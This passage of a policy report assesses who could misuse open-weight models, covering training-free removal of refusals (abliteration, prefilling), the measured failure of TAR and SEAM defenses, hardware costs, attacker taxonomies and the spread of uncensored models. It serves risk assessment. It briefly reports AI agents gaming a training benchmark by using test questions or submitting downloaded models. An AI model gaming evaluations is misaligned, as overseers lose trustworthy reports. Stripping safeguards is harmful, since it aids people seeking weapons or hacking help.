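The attacks required little skill, partly because other people had already done some of the work. Struppek and colleagues wrote most of the openings with an abliterated model that someone else had published, so they didn't have to alter one themselves. Prefilling was not always needed. One version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests when they asked each one 115 times without it.

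In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defenses meant to make models resist tampering. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks so that its refusals survive fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Both are designed for attackers who train the model, but Kuo and colleagues attacked without training.

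They made 96 differently edited versions of an 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful answer. They also checked how well an attacker would do with fewer versions, picked either at random or after trials on sample requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Defense and test | No attack | 1 version at random | 10 at random | 10 picked after trials | All 96 |
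|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2 | 4 | 26 | 70 | 73 |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0 | 4 | 28 | 96 | 96 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1 | 5 | 36 | 93 | 93 |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 26 |

Someone who edited the SEAM model once, blindly, would have gained almost nothing, but someone who could run trials and keep the ten best versions would have gained nearly everything. Getting the better result takes either know-how or patience, since a program can run the trials on a model this small with little supervision. Downloading a good version that someone else has posted doesn't require know-how or patience.

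TAR held up much better on BeaverTails, so defenses can still matter at the lowest tier. Kuo and colleagues also built a defense against abliteration that cut the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 percent, but many of the attacks still worked.

Prefilling was much less effective for Kuo and colleagues than for Struppek and colleagues, adding fewer than ten percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter models. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening, while Struppek and colleagues had 115 to choose from, and the two groups tested different models. An assessor who tried only one opening and found that the model still refused could easily conclude that the model was safer than it is.

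All this makes it hard to defend a lowest tier of attackers who can only type requests and accept refusals. Many people may still not want to remove a model's safeguards, but training-free attacks greatly reduce the skill needed to do so. An assessor would be safer assuming that even a hobbyist can get at knowledge the model already has.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which also found such defenses brittle against attacks that involve no training, calls for testing attacks on the model's input, on its internal activity as it runs, and on its weights. These categories rank attacks rather than attackers, but they could still help evaluators choose what to simulate. An attacker at the lowest tier can certainly write the input, and whether they can carry out the other two kinds of attack depends on which tools are available.

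### How often do less skilled people fail?

There is little direct evidence of how much skill these attacks require. Researchers carried out all of them. Undergraduates took part in one, but only to write prompts, and no study gave beginners a whole attack to carry out and counted the successes. People who try at home and fail have little reason to publish the result, so the public record probably makes the attacks look easier than they are. Kuo and colleagues' random picks are the closest thing to a test of unskilled attempts, and most of them failed on the first try.

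Attackers who want to use an open-weight model for hacking may not need to remove its refusals. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. K3's limited ability held its attacks back. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 initial access to it. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

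### Whether size keeps hobbyists out

Someone who has removed a model's refusals still has to run it, and the largest open-weight models are very big. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2-Chat. Martindale (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that K3 "still needs serious hardware to deploy at scale". Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size. Moonshot AI published the successor's weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

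K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models. To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in GPU memory. Two published setups for K3 use hardware that a hobbyist is unlikely to own. AMD recommends a machine with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, includes a ready-made configuration that spreads K3 over 16 GPUs in two machines.

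*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty H100s would only just hold K3's weights, so an attacker might rent 24, in three machines of eight, which would cost $60 to $72 an hour.

| RAND level | Maximum budget | Time on 24 rented H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 14 to 17 hours |
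| OC2 | $10,000 | 6 to 7 days |
| OC3 | $1 million | More than a year and a half |

This estimate is rough, since newer chips may be cheaper for the job and setting up the machines also takes paid time. But it suggests that the model's size limits how long a hobbyist can use it more than whether they can use it at all. Fourteen hours is plenty of time to ask questions about a weapon, but it is short for a hacking campaign in which the model has to work through hundreds of failed attempts. A group at OC2 could keep up such a campaign for only about a week.

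An attacker who rents hardware also loses some of the privacy and control that make a downloaded model attractive, because the rental company has their payment details and can close the account. A hobbyist who cares about this could run a smaller model at home and accept weaker help.

It may be possible to run K3 more slowly on cheaper hardware. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, so it needs a lot of memory but less computation than its size suggests. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes using second-hand servers with ordinary memory and some help from a GPU, instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. The post doesn't test this setup, but it would only have to be fast enough for one person willing to wait.

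Size is a stronger barrier to capability training, because training a model normally takes far more memory than running it. Chan and colleagues list methods that reduce the difference, including one that cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Even so, a hobbyist who can afford to query K3 for a day probably can't afford to train it on biology.

The barrier also applies only to people who have to run the model themselves. One group with enough money could run an altered K3 and sell access to people who couldn't afford to run it, and they would need only an account.

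### AI agents as substitute engineers

The Kimi K2.5 attack required an expert, but an attacker might be able to get some of that expertise from another AI model. AI agents, which can run programs and work through long tasks on their own, can already train other models.

Rank and colleagues measured how well AI agents could train small models. They gave each agent one H100 GPU, internet access, ten hours and a small model that had been through only the first stage of training. The agent had to raise the model's score on one test, such as mathematics, programming or health advice. It was given no starter code, training data or human help. The study used four models and seven tests, for 28 combinations.

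In one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write code. Its first training attempt ran for almost six hours and timed out. It then cut the number of examples, sped up the training and fixed an error that stopped the finished model from loading. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from zero to 37 percent. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and the GPU would have cost at most about $30.

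Scores have risen quickly in 2026. The November results below come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a team of agents built for this kind of work. The figures are weighted averages over all the tests, in percent.

| Who did the training | Published | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Nobody (the small models as supplied) | March | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, open-weight | March | 10.3 |
| GLM-5, open-weight | March | 13.9 |
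| Claude Opus 4.6, closed | March | 23.2 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | November | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, closed | November | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer using GLM-5.2, open-weight | November | 39.0 |
| The small models' own developers | – | 51.1 |

Some of the improvement may come from the software around the agents. In March, one OpenAI model scored less than half as high in a general-purpose program as in OpenAI's own, and Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 also ran in different programs. But the best agents have closed much of the gap with the professional teams, which had thousands of GPU-hours and were training for many purposes at once. Agents sometimes beat the professionals on a single narrow skill, as several did at getting a model to call other software correctly.

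The top score belongs to an open-weight model. This matters for attacker tiers because an attacker could remove such an agent's refusals, run it privately, and use it for malicious fine-tuning.

TrainExplorer also shows how software can supply skill. Its agents choose methods from a library built from more than 300 research papers. In a test on the smallest model, leaving out this planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5. Someone has to build the library, but a person who uses the finished system doesn't need to have read the papers. The person who runs a tool for altering models can therefore be different from the person who built it, just as the user of a modified model can be different from the person who modified it.

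None of these tests involved a harmful skill, and there are reasons to expect worse results on one. Mathematics and programming have good public data, and a computer can mark the answers. For a dangerous biological technique, the data may be unpublished and the only reliable test may be an experiment. The nearest equivalent in PostTrainBench is a set of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. TrainExplorer scored 31.8 percent and the developers' own versions scored 36.2 percent, so the models may have been too small to learn much science. Agents have also trained only small models that fit easily on one GPU, and training K3 would be very different.

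An attacker also has to know whether the training worked. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check for cheating, and caught some agents training on the test questions and others handing in a finished model they had downloaded instead of one they had trained. A novice who asked an agent to make a model better at virology might receive one with an excellent score and no new ability, and would have no good way to tell. A virologist could find out by questioning the model. Agents may therefore help Zhang's microbiologist, who knows the field but has only modest skill with AI, more than they help someone who lacks both.

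## A threat-actor taxonomy for open-weight releases, June 2026

Zhang's taxonomy of June 2026 rates an attacker's knowledge of biology separately from their ability to alter a model. It also rates their organization, infrastructure, money and time. It covers hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang wrote it as a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mainly for developers deciding whether to release a model's weights.

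### One word, several attackers

Zhang began by copying out every description of an attacker in the safety policies of 12 AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Three companies, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no attackers at all, and two more described none for hacking. Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published very little about the attackers they worry about, although they have the least control over their models after release.

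Even where descriptions exist, the word "moderately" can refer to very different attackers. Amazon's "moderately skilled" hacker might have an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published biosecurity profiles in 2024 that include "moderately capable groups". According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reuses the profiles, such a group has hundreds of researchers.

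Zhang found more careful profiles scattered across policy documents, biosecurity research and the vocabularies that security analysts use to share intelligence. These profiles serve different purposes and weren't designed to fit together. RAND's levels leave out machine-learning skill, STIX has no scale for knowledge of biology, and the Centre's profiles cover only biological misuse. A developer worried about both hacking and biological misuse would have to combine them without a guide to which levels correspond.

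This makes test results hard to compare. Zhang points to a similar problem in finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance records. The correlations between agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies rated explained only 38 percent of the disagreement, so a shared list of attacker attributes would probably remove only part of the confusion.

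### The six scales

Zhang built the taxonomy using a method that three information-systems researchers published in 2013. The method begins with a rule for what to include, and Zhang's rule was that each scale should describe a capacity that would help someone cause harm with an AI system.

Zhang then looked for capacities that recur in four works: RAND's operational-capacity levels, a 2026 RAND report on testing AI agents' biological abilities, a 2001 analysis of how to deter terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides a cyberattack into seven stages. All four discuss technical skill in some form. Zhang identified knowledge of the harmful field as a capacity from the literature on biosecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and infrastructure from the Kill Chain and the biology report. Organization, money and time appear in RAND's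 levels.

| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: writes prompts in existing apps | Intermediate: runs and controls a copy of the model | Advanced: builds software and multi-step workflows around models | Expert: changes the weights | Pioneer: makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: has no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work independently | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
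| Organizational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person, or 2–4 people sharing all the work | Group: about 4–12 people with an informal leader | Specialized: 12–30 people with defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people under central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, with knowledge that outlasts any member |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted resources, often through an institution | Dedicated: purpose-built resources under the attacker's own control | Extensive: large facilities that can run for a long time | – |
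| Financial capacity (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–$50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–$1 million | High: $1 million–$10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Impulsive: under a day | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: 1–6 months | Enduring: over 6 months |

A complete profile takes one level from each row. The radicalized microbiologist, for example, is S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. An assessor who is unsure about an attacker or wants to cover many can give a range, such as T1–T3 for anyone who spends up to a month.

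Zhang asks assessors to fill in every row, because an empty row shows that they have left something out. The separate rows also help assessors include attackers who would be easy to overlook. Zhang's example, taken from *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), is a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time. As *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) points out, that framework includes levels of attacker capability but centers on tasks. Zhang would have assessors choose an attacker first and then the tasks.

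### Skill with AI

The technical scale covers only what a person can do with AI models. Zhang adapted it from the skill levels in STIX and checked the order against the contents of AI courses, including one at Stanford. People at S1 depend on someone else's app, while those at S2 can run a model themselves. At S3 they can also connect a model to other software, give it a lasting memory and have it work through long tasks, and at S4 they can change the weights.

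S4, the most important level for an open-weight release, covers abliteration, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pre-training. It would include both the expert who removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals in ten hours and an engineer who can pre-train a large model. An assessor therefore can't use this scale to separate people who can only remove refusals from people who can do capability training. According to Zhang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a finer distinction in 2024 by rating the ability to customize a model separately from the ability to train one from scratch.

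Ready-made tools also make attackers hard to classify. Zhang describes the levels as roughly cumulative and places people at the highest one they can reach. A hobbyist who downloads and runs an abliteration program has changed a model's weights, which is S4, and so would count as an expert even if they couldn't build any of the software that defines S3. AI agents that fine-tune models on request make the problem worse, because Zhang doesn't specify whether help from another AI counts toward the attacker's own skill.

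### Skill in the field of harm

Zhang's scale for domain knowledge covers only what attackers already know about biology, hacking or another harmful field, excluding help from AI. This knowledge affects what they need from a model.

The levels draw on Stuart Dreyfus's five stages of learning a skill and on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research into weapons programs. Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes three groups: novices have a general education, "sub-experts" know the theory well but have never developed a weapon, and experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience. Practical experience matters because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. This includes things people could write down but usually don't, physical skills, and habits that scientists pick up from working with one another, and Ouagrham-Gormley identifies the lack of it as a major constraint on weapons programs.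 A model that explains theory well could therefore help someone reach P3 but still leave them far from P4.

The boundary between P3 and P4 depends on how narrowly the assessor defines the field. Zhang rates the microbiologist P3, able to plan an approach but not to carry it out and troubleshoot it alone. Someone with graduate training in microbiology can probably troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work, which would be P4, so the P3 rating makes sense only if the field is weapons development.

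The Centre's profiles combine knowledge with staff and facilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a version that also gives, for each profile, experts' guesses about how much two abilities of an AI model would help.

| Profile | Staff | Knowledge of biology | Facilities | Help from expert scientific reasoning | Help from laboratory troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
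| Moderately capable group | Hundreds | PhD level, but not world-class | Sophisticated, such as a biotech company's | Considerable | Moderate |
| Somewhat capable group | Tens | PhD level in narrow fields | Possibly a university laboratory | Considerable | Significant |
| Highly skilled individual | One | Postdoctoral level in specific fields | Limited | Considerable | Significant |
| Novice | One | Below undergraduate level | Basic, at home | Not listed | Significant |

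The expected help doesn't simply rise or fall with the attacker's ability. Novices are expected to gain from troubleshooting but are not listed among those who would gain considerably from scientific reasoning, perhaps because they couldn't act on it. The tests in the same report could not check these hypotheses, because the models answered sets of questions on their own, with no human users. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 45.1 percent at finding errors in laboratory protocols, against 38.4 percent for human experts. That score would be the same whichever attacker the assessors had in mind, so it can't show who would benefit most.

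Other biosecurity researchers also want people described more precisely. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) call for exact descriptions of the people whose scores serve as a baseline, and for threat models that account for past attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for separate results by user group and level of expertise.

An AI agent could also supply skills that belong to both of Zhang's scales, such as operating specialist biology software, which takes some knowledge of both computing and biology. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could select such tools and take the first steps in using them. The researchers concluded that this could lower the expertise needed, but recommended further tests of whether agents can use the tools for design.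 If agents get better at using these tools, a person at S1 and P2 may be able to do things that now require higher levels on both scales.

Biosecurity profiles also differ in the most capable actor they cover. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only lone individuals and very small groups, and leaves misuse by states to a separate analysis. None of the four profiles in the table describes a state with world-class scientists. But Richard Moulange, a co-author of the Centre's 2024 study, told 80,000 Hours that people should be deeply concerned about AI helping even a country like Russia build worse biological weapons. Zhang's scales can describe such a program by assigning it the top level in every row, but they give little indication of what AI would add to it.

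### Where the other boundaries come from

Zhang set the funding tiers by looking for clusters in what real attackers had spent, adjusted to 2026 dollars, and then checking what each amount would buy. The main source is a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, which puts them near the top of F3. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin, which puts it well into F5. Zhang associates F5 mostly with states and calls its boundary preliminary because there are few cases.

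The terrorist figures are the cost of a single plot, while the source's figure for the ransomware group Conti, which Zhang places at F4, is about $6 million for a year of salaries, tools and services spread over many attacks. The scale is also meant to measure the money available to an attacker, and a cell that spent $5,000 may have had much more. Most of the plots involved no AI, so they can't show how much an attacker would pay to alter a model. Zhang's price checks help more with that. They put a cluster of chips for fine-tuning in F3, for instance, and malicious fine-tuning on the scale of OpenAI's 2025 study in F4.

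The time scale has two main sources. One is a study of terrorism in the United States, with usable dates for 272 of its 1,360 cases. About 5 percent of these attackers planned for less than a day, and a fifth for ten days or less. A quarter planned for 286 days or more. The other is data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a computer network before detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42 percent of intruders were there for a week or less, and about 12 percent for more than six months.

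Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases, since one measures preparation and the other measures only the time after the intruder gets in. Mandiant's figures also depend on the defenders, because a skilled intruder will last longer against a careless company than against a good one. Zhang set the boundaries at a day, a week, a month and six months, without taking them directly from either source. The terrorism cases, for example, divide into quarters at about 20, 95 and 285 days. Zhang included the two short levels because AI may let attackers work much faster than in the past.

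The organization scale comes largely from Joshua Kilberg's 2012 model of how terrorist groups organize themselves, which Kilberg applied to 254 cases. Each level adds one feature to the level below: first leadership, then defined roles, then central command, and finally the ability to preserve knowledge when members leave. Zhang also gives each level a range of group sizes, but size and structure don't always match. Defined roles first appear at C3, the level for groups of 12 to 30, yet many cybercriminals divide up their work in much smaller groups. A five-person gang with a coder, a negotiator and a money launderer would be C3 by structure but C2 by size, since C2 covers groups of about 4 to 12.

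The infrastructure levels depend on access, then control, then scale. An attacker who uses a university laboratory is at I2 because the university can lock them out. An attacker who owns a private laboratory or a computing cluster is at I3. This distinction comes from the Diamond Model, a method for analyzing cyberattacks that separates infrastructure the attacker owns from infrastructure owned by someone else.

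Control matters at the bottom of the scale too, but the levels don't show it. I1 includes both the attacker's own home computer and rented computing power, which the provider can cut off. For someone trying to misuse an open-weight model in private, a good home computer may be more useful than a university's machines, even though it ranks lower.

Zhang judged that the finished taxonomy met all 13 conditions from the 2013 method, but parts of this self-assessment are generous. One condition requires the taxonomist to examine a representative sample of the things being classified. Zhang reviewed research on attackers instead of rating a sample of real ones on all six scales. Another condition requires that the levels within a scale not overlap, but a group of four people fits both C1 and C2.

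A stronger check would be to have several assessors rate the same attackers independently and see how often they agree. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other response to the taxonomy. Lack of validation is a common weakness in the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, for instance, offers its risk tiers as a heuristic for coordinating policy, not as a validated scoring system.

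### Turning a profile into a test

Zhang wants developers to commit to a profile before they design a test. In their safety policies, they would describe the attackers they worry about, using all six scales. In the documentation for each new model, they would explain how the tests reflected those attackers. An independent body would check both documents, much as auditors check companies' quality management under ISO 9001, and would keep a public registry of profiles and results. Economists have a similar registry for their trials, which makes it harder to change the plan after seeing the results.

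The auditors would check that a developer had described an attacker fully and followed its own description, but not whether the developer had picked the right attacker. A developer could therefore pass by testing the model properly against a weak attacker, although outsiders could see that choice. The system also starts from published safety policies, so it would miss any open-weight developer that doesn't have one.

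Zhang gives one piece of design advice for each scale but doesn't carry either of the two example attackers through to a full test. Applied to the microbiologist, the advice would lead to something like this:

| Level | What the test would use |
|---|---|
| S2 | Attacks available to someone who can run the model but not alter it, such as jailbreak prompts (wording designed to get around refusals) and prefilling |
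| P3 | Participants with a PhD or postdoctoral experience, or hints that replace the steps such a person would already know |
| C1 | One participant working alone |
| I2 | The software and equipment of a shared university laboratory |
| F1 | Less than $1,000 for computing and everything else |
| T4 | One to six months, with extra time at the start to learn how the test works |

The hints at P3 help prevent a common error. If an AI model working alone fails at a step the microbiologist could do without help, the test ends early and makes the model look safer than it is. With the hint, the model can go on to the steps where the attacker would need its help. Extra time at the start also helps avoid underestimating the risk, because participants who spend most of a short test learning the software may seem less capable than a real attacker would be.

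For the criminal gang, the test would run over several sessions, and participants could divide the work. Zhang also suggests that developers consider spending much more on tests that simulate well-funded attackers, since tests run on a small budget may understate what such attackers could do.

Zhang gives no rule for when to stop. The levels for money and time suggest stopping when the simulated attacker would have run out of either. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the microbiologist's money would run out first, because $1,000 would rent the necessary chips for less than a day. But I2 can include a university's computers, which might let the attacker continue for months. Few developers would delay a release for a six-month test, so assessors would have to run a shorter one and estimate what the remaining time would add. F5 and T5 have no upper limit, so assessors would have to choose their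 own limits for the strongest attackers.

The two examples also show how easily ratings can vary. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience with AI beyond consumer apps, which sounds like S1, but the rating is S2. The gang rents its infrastructure and uses hacking tools that anyone can buy, yet its rating is I3, the level for purpose-built resources under the attacker's own control. These differences would change the tests. Attackers at S1 wouldn't run the model themselves and would need to find it on a website, where the host might have added filters.

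Both attackers are below S4, so neither can alter a model's weights. But either could download a copy from which someone else had already removed the refusals, and running that copy takes only S2. An assessor who followed the profiles literally would test only the version the developer released, because none of the six scales records which altered versions an attacker can get. The assessor would have to add that to each attacker's profile and write a separate profile for whoever made the alteration.

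## Four types of actor and the passing on of modified models, November 2026

In November 2026, the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a framework centered on which altered models an attacker can download, which Zhang's scales don't record. In it, Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a released model into four types, and argue that what these types can pass to one another matters more than what any of them can do alone.

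| Type | What they are assumed to have | What they can do to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing programs for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways around safeguards | Use it without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | One machine for AI work and publicly available tools | Edit it, or fine-tune it with cheap methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights |
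| Professional teams | Engineering capacity | Edit it, retrain all its weights, build agents around it and optimize the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Technical expertise, data of their own, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Roughly what the developer itself could do |

Tse and colleagues separate the types by the kind of change a person can make to a model, and give no budgets, staff numbers or time limits. The types don't go out of date when computing gets cheaper, but an assessor can't use them to work out what someone with $10,000 could do. The top type depends on a comparison with "a developer team", and developers vary widely in size.

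The two middle types overlap, because both can edit a model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the refusals from GLM-5.3 as a test, using about 2,200 GPU-hours at a cost of roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. A single machine with eight GPUs could do the work in 11 or 12 days, or in about three with experience, if it had enough memory for the model. A skilled developer has one machine, but experience saves so much time and money that a professional team has an advantage.

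All four types describe an actor's skill with AI and access to computing power. A virologist who has never trained a model and a teenager who knows no biology are both ordinary users, so the label is a poor guide to how dangerous either would be with an altered model.

### From one modifier to many users

In the main argument, a release reaches all four types of actor at once because the developer can't choose who gets the weights. Someone with enough skill then removes the safeguards and publishes the altered copy. Ordinary users can download and run that copy, although they couldn't have made it.

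Redistribution affects how an assessor should read OpenAI's test with a single strong attacker, because it may make a weaker attacker almost as capable. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, even if most people who download the model are ordinary users.

The argument depends on someone choosing to publish. Many people publish models without refusals, but they may be less willing to publish models trained to have new capabilities. A group that spent $1 million teaching a model about pathogens would have good reasons to keep it private. The more likely publisher is someone who means no harm, such as the biology start-up in METR's example.

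### What people have published

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers altered models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It counts 3,471 originals, whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.

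At least 1,055 accounts published altered models of their own, and at least 1,011 published compressed copies. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published altered models also published compressed copies, so one person often alters a model, another compresses it and a third uses it. Compressing is also much more concentrated than altering. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, while 61 percent of the people who altered models published only one.

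Tse and colleagues expect professional teams or well-resourced actors to remove the safeguards, but much less skilled people can now do it, at least with small models. According to 10a Labs, the work required some knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025. A free tool then reduced it to a single command, so the person doing it might not count as a skilled developer. The number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

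10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the one-command tool appeared, while a popular program for downloading and running models was maturing. Convenient packaging may do more than the number of altered models to increase use by ordinary people.

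*Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face in 2025. That is over three times the number of originals 10a Labs found, but close to 10a Labs' total of 12,360 repositories, which includes copies, merged models and datasets. The two counts use different definitions, and several repositories may hold the same model. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify what it found and did not check the results against human judgments.

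Vonk reports that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Z.AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, has since listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, along with 410,074 downloads of the original in a month. The list includes only versions on Hugging Face that their makers linked to the original, so it could easily miss some.

Downloads of altered models are very uneven. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8 percent had more than 10,000, and the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since one person can download it many times or pass a copy to others.

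### What is known about malicious use

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 projects, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The other 75 percent of projects could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

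There is much less evidence about organized groups. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Neither case shows a criminal group or state using a model that someone else had altered.

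The best-documented harm is still synthetic child sexual abuse material that people make with modified image generators. These cases support the argument that modified models can spread to many users, but they are weaker evidence about hacking or biological weapons, where a user may need a much more capable model and has more work to do after getting an answer.

As with Kimi K3, some attackers may not need a modified copy of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. GLM-5.3 refuses some direct requests to attack critical systems, but in Anthropic's simulated tests it complied 64 percent of the time when testers gave it a false cover story, which requires no change to the weights. The less reliably the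 original model refuses, the less a redistributed modified copy adds to what an ordinary user can already do.

### Concentrated risk and wide distribution

Tse and colleagues write that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also write that a single modification can give many users access to an unsafe model, which seems to conflict with the first claim.

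Whether both are true depends on how users get access to the altered model.

| Altered model | What an ordinary user needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, downloaded | A laptop or gaming computer | Many people, though the model is weaker |
| Very large, downloaded | Expensive or rented hardware and the ability to set it up | Mainly people with money or technical help |
| Very large, hosted by someone else | An account | Potentially many people, until the host loses access or shuts down |

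Most of the evidence on redistribution concerns small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of entries had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for running it at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with 16 bits in a common uncompressed format. Even with such heavy compression, the model is far too big for most home computers. Only a small minority of people could therefore run an altered copy themselves, even if it were free to everyone.

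Both claims can be true if most redistributed models are small and the most dangerous ones are large. They can also both be true of the same large model if "users" means many companies, laboratories and well-equipped groups. In either case, the modification does not reach the general public at full strength.

Hosting is harder to reconcile with the first claim. One company in 10a Labs' study paid a developer to make an uncensored model and sells access to it for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Another 110 of the GitHub projects mention the messaging app Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by chatting with a bot. Anyone who offered an altered frontier model this way would still need hardware and skill, and would become a target for police, payment companies and cloud providers.

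Z.AI's license does little to constrain such hosts. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, only organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to outside customers. A small company would be exempt, and a criminal would presumably ignore the license.

The concentration may also be temporary. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when people can use it online, when the weights come out, and when each kind of actor can deploy it. The last date depends on memory, chips, setup work and the availability of smaller derivatives. A well-equipped group might be able to deploy the model on the day the weights come out, while a hobbyist could have to wait years, or much less if someone makes a good small derivative.

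### How the actor types affect a release decision

Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four factors. Three determine how much risk a release creates: where people will deploy the model, who or what could cause harm with it, and what it can do. The fourth is society's ability to withstand and recover from that harm. The risk becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework relies on overall judgment and has no formula or numerical limits.

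The actor types help identify who could cause harm. Because a release reaches all of them, Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability that might be acceptable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open-weight one. They don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They also don't set separate thresholds for the four types, although one of the main reasons to have tiers is to compare a severe danger that only a well-resourced actor could produce with a lesser one that any ordinary user could. This leaves developers with little guidance on how to make that comparison.

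The judgment places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
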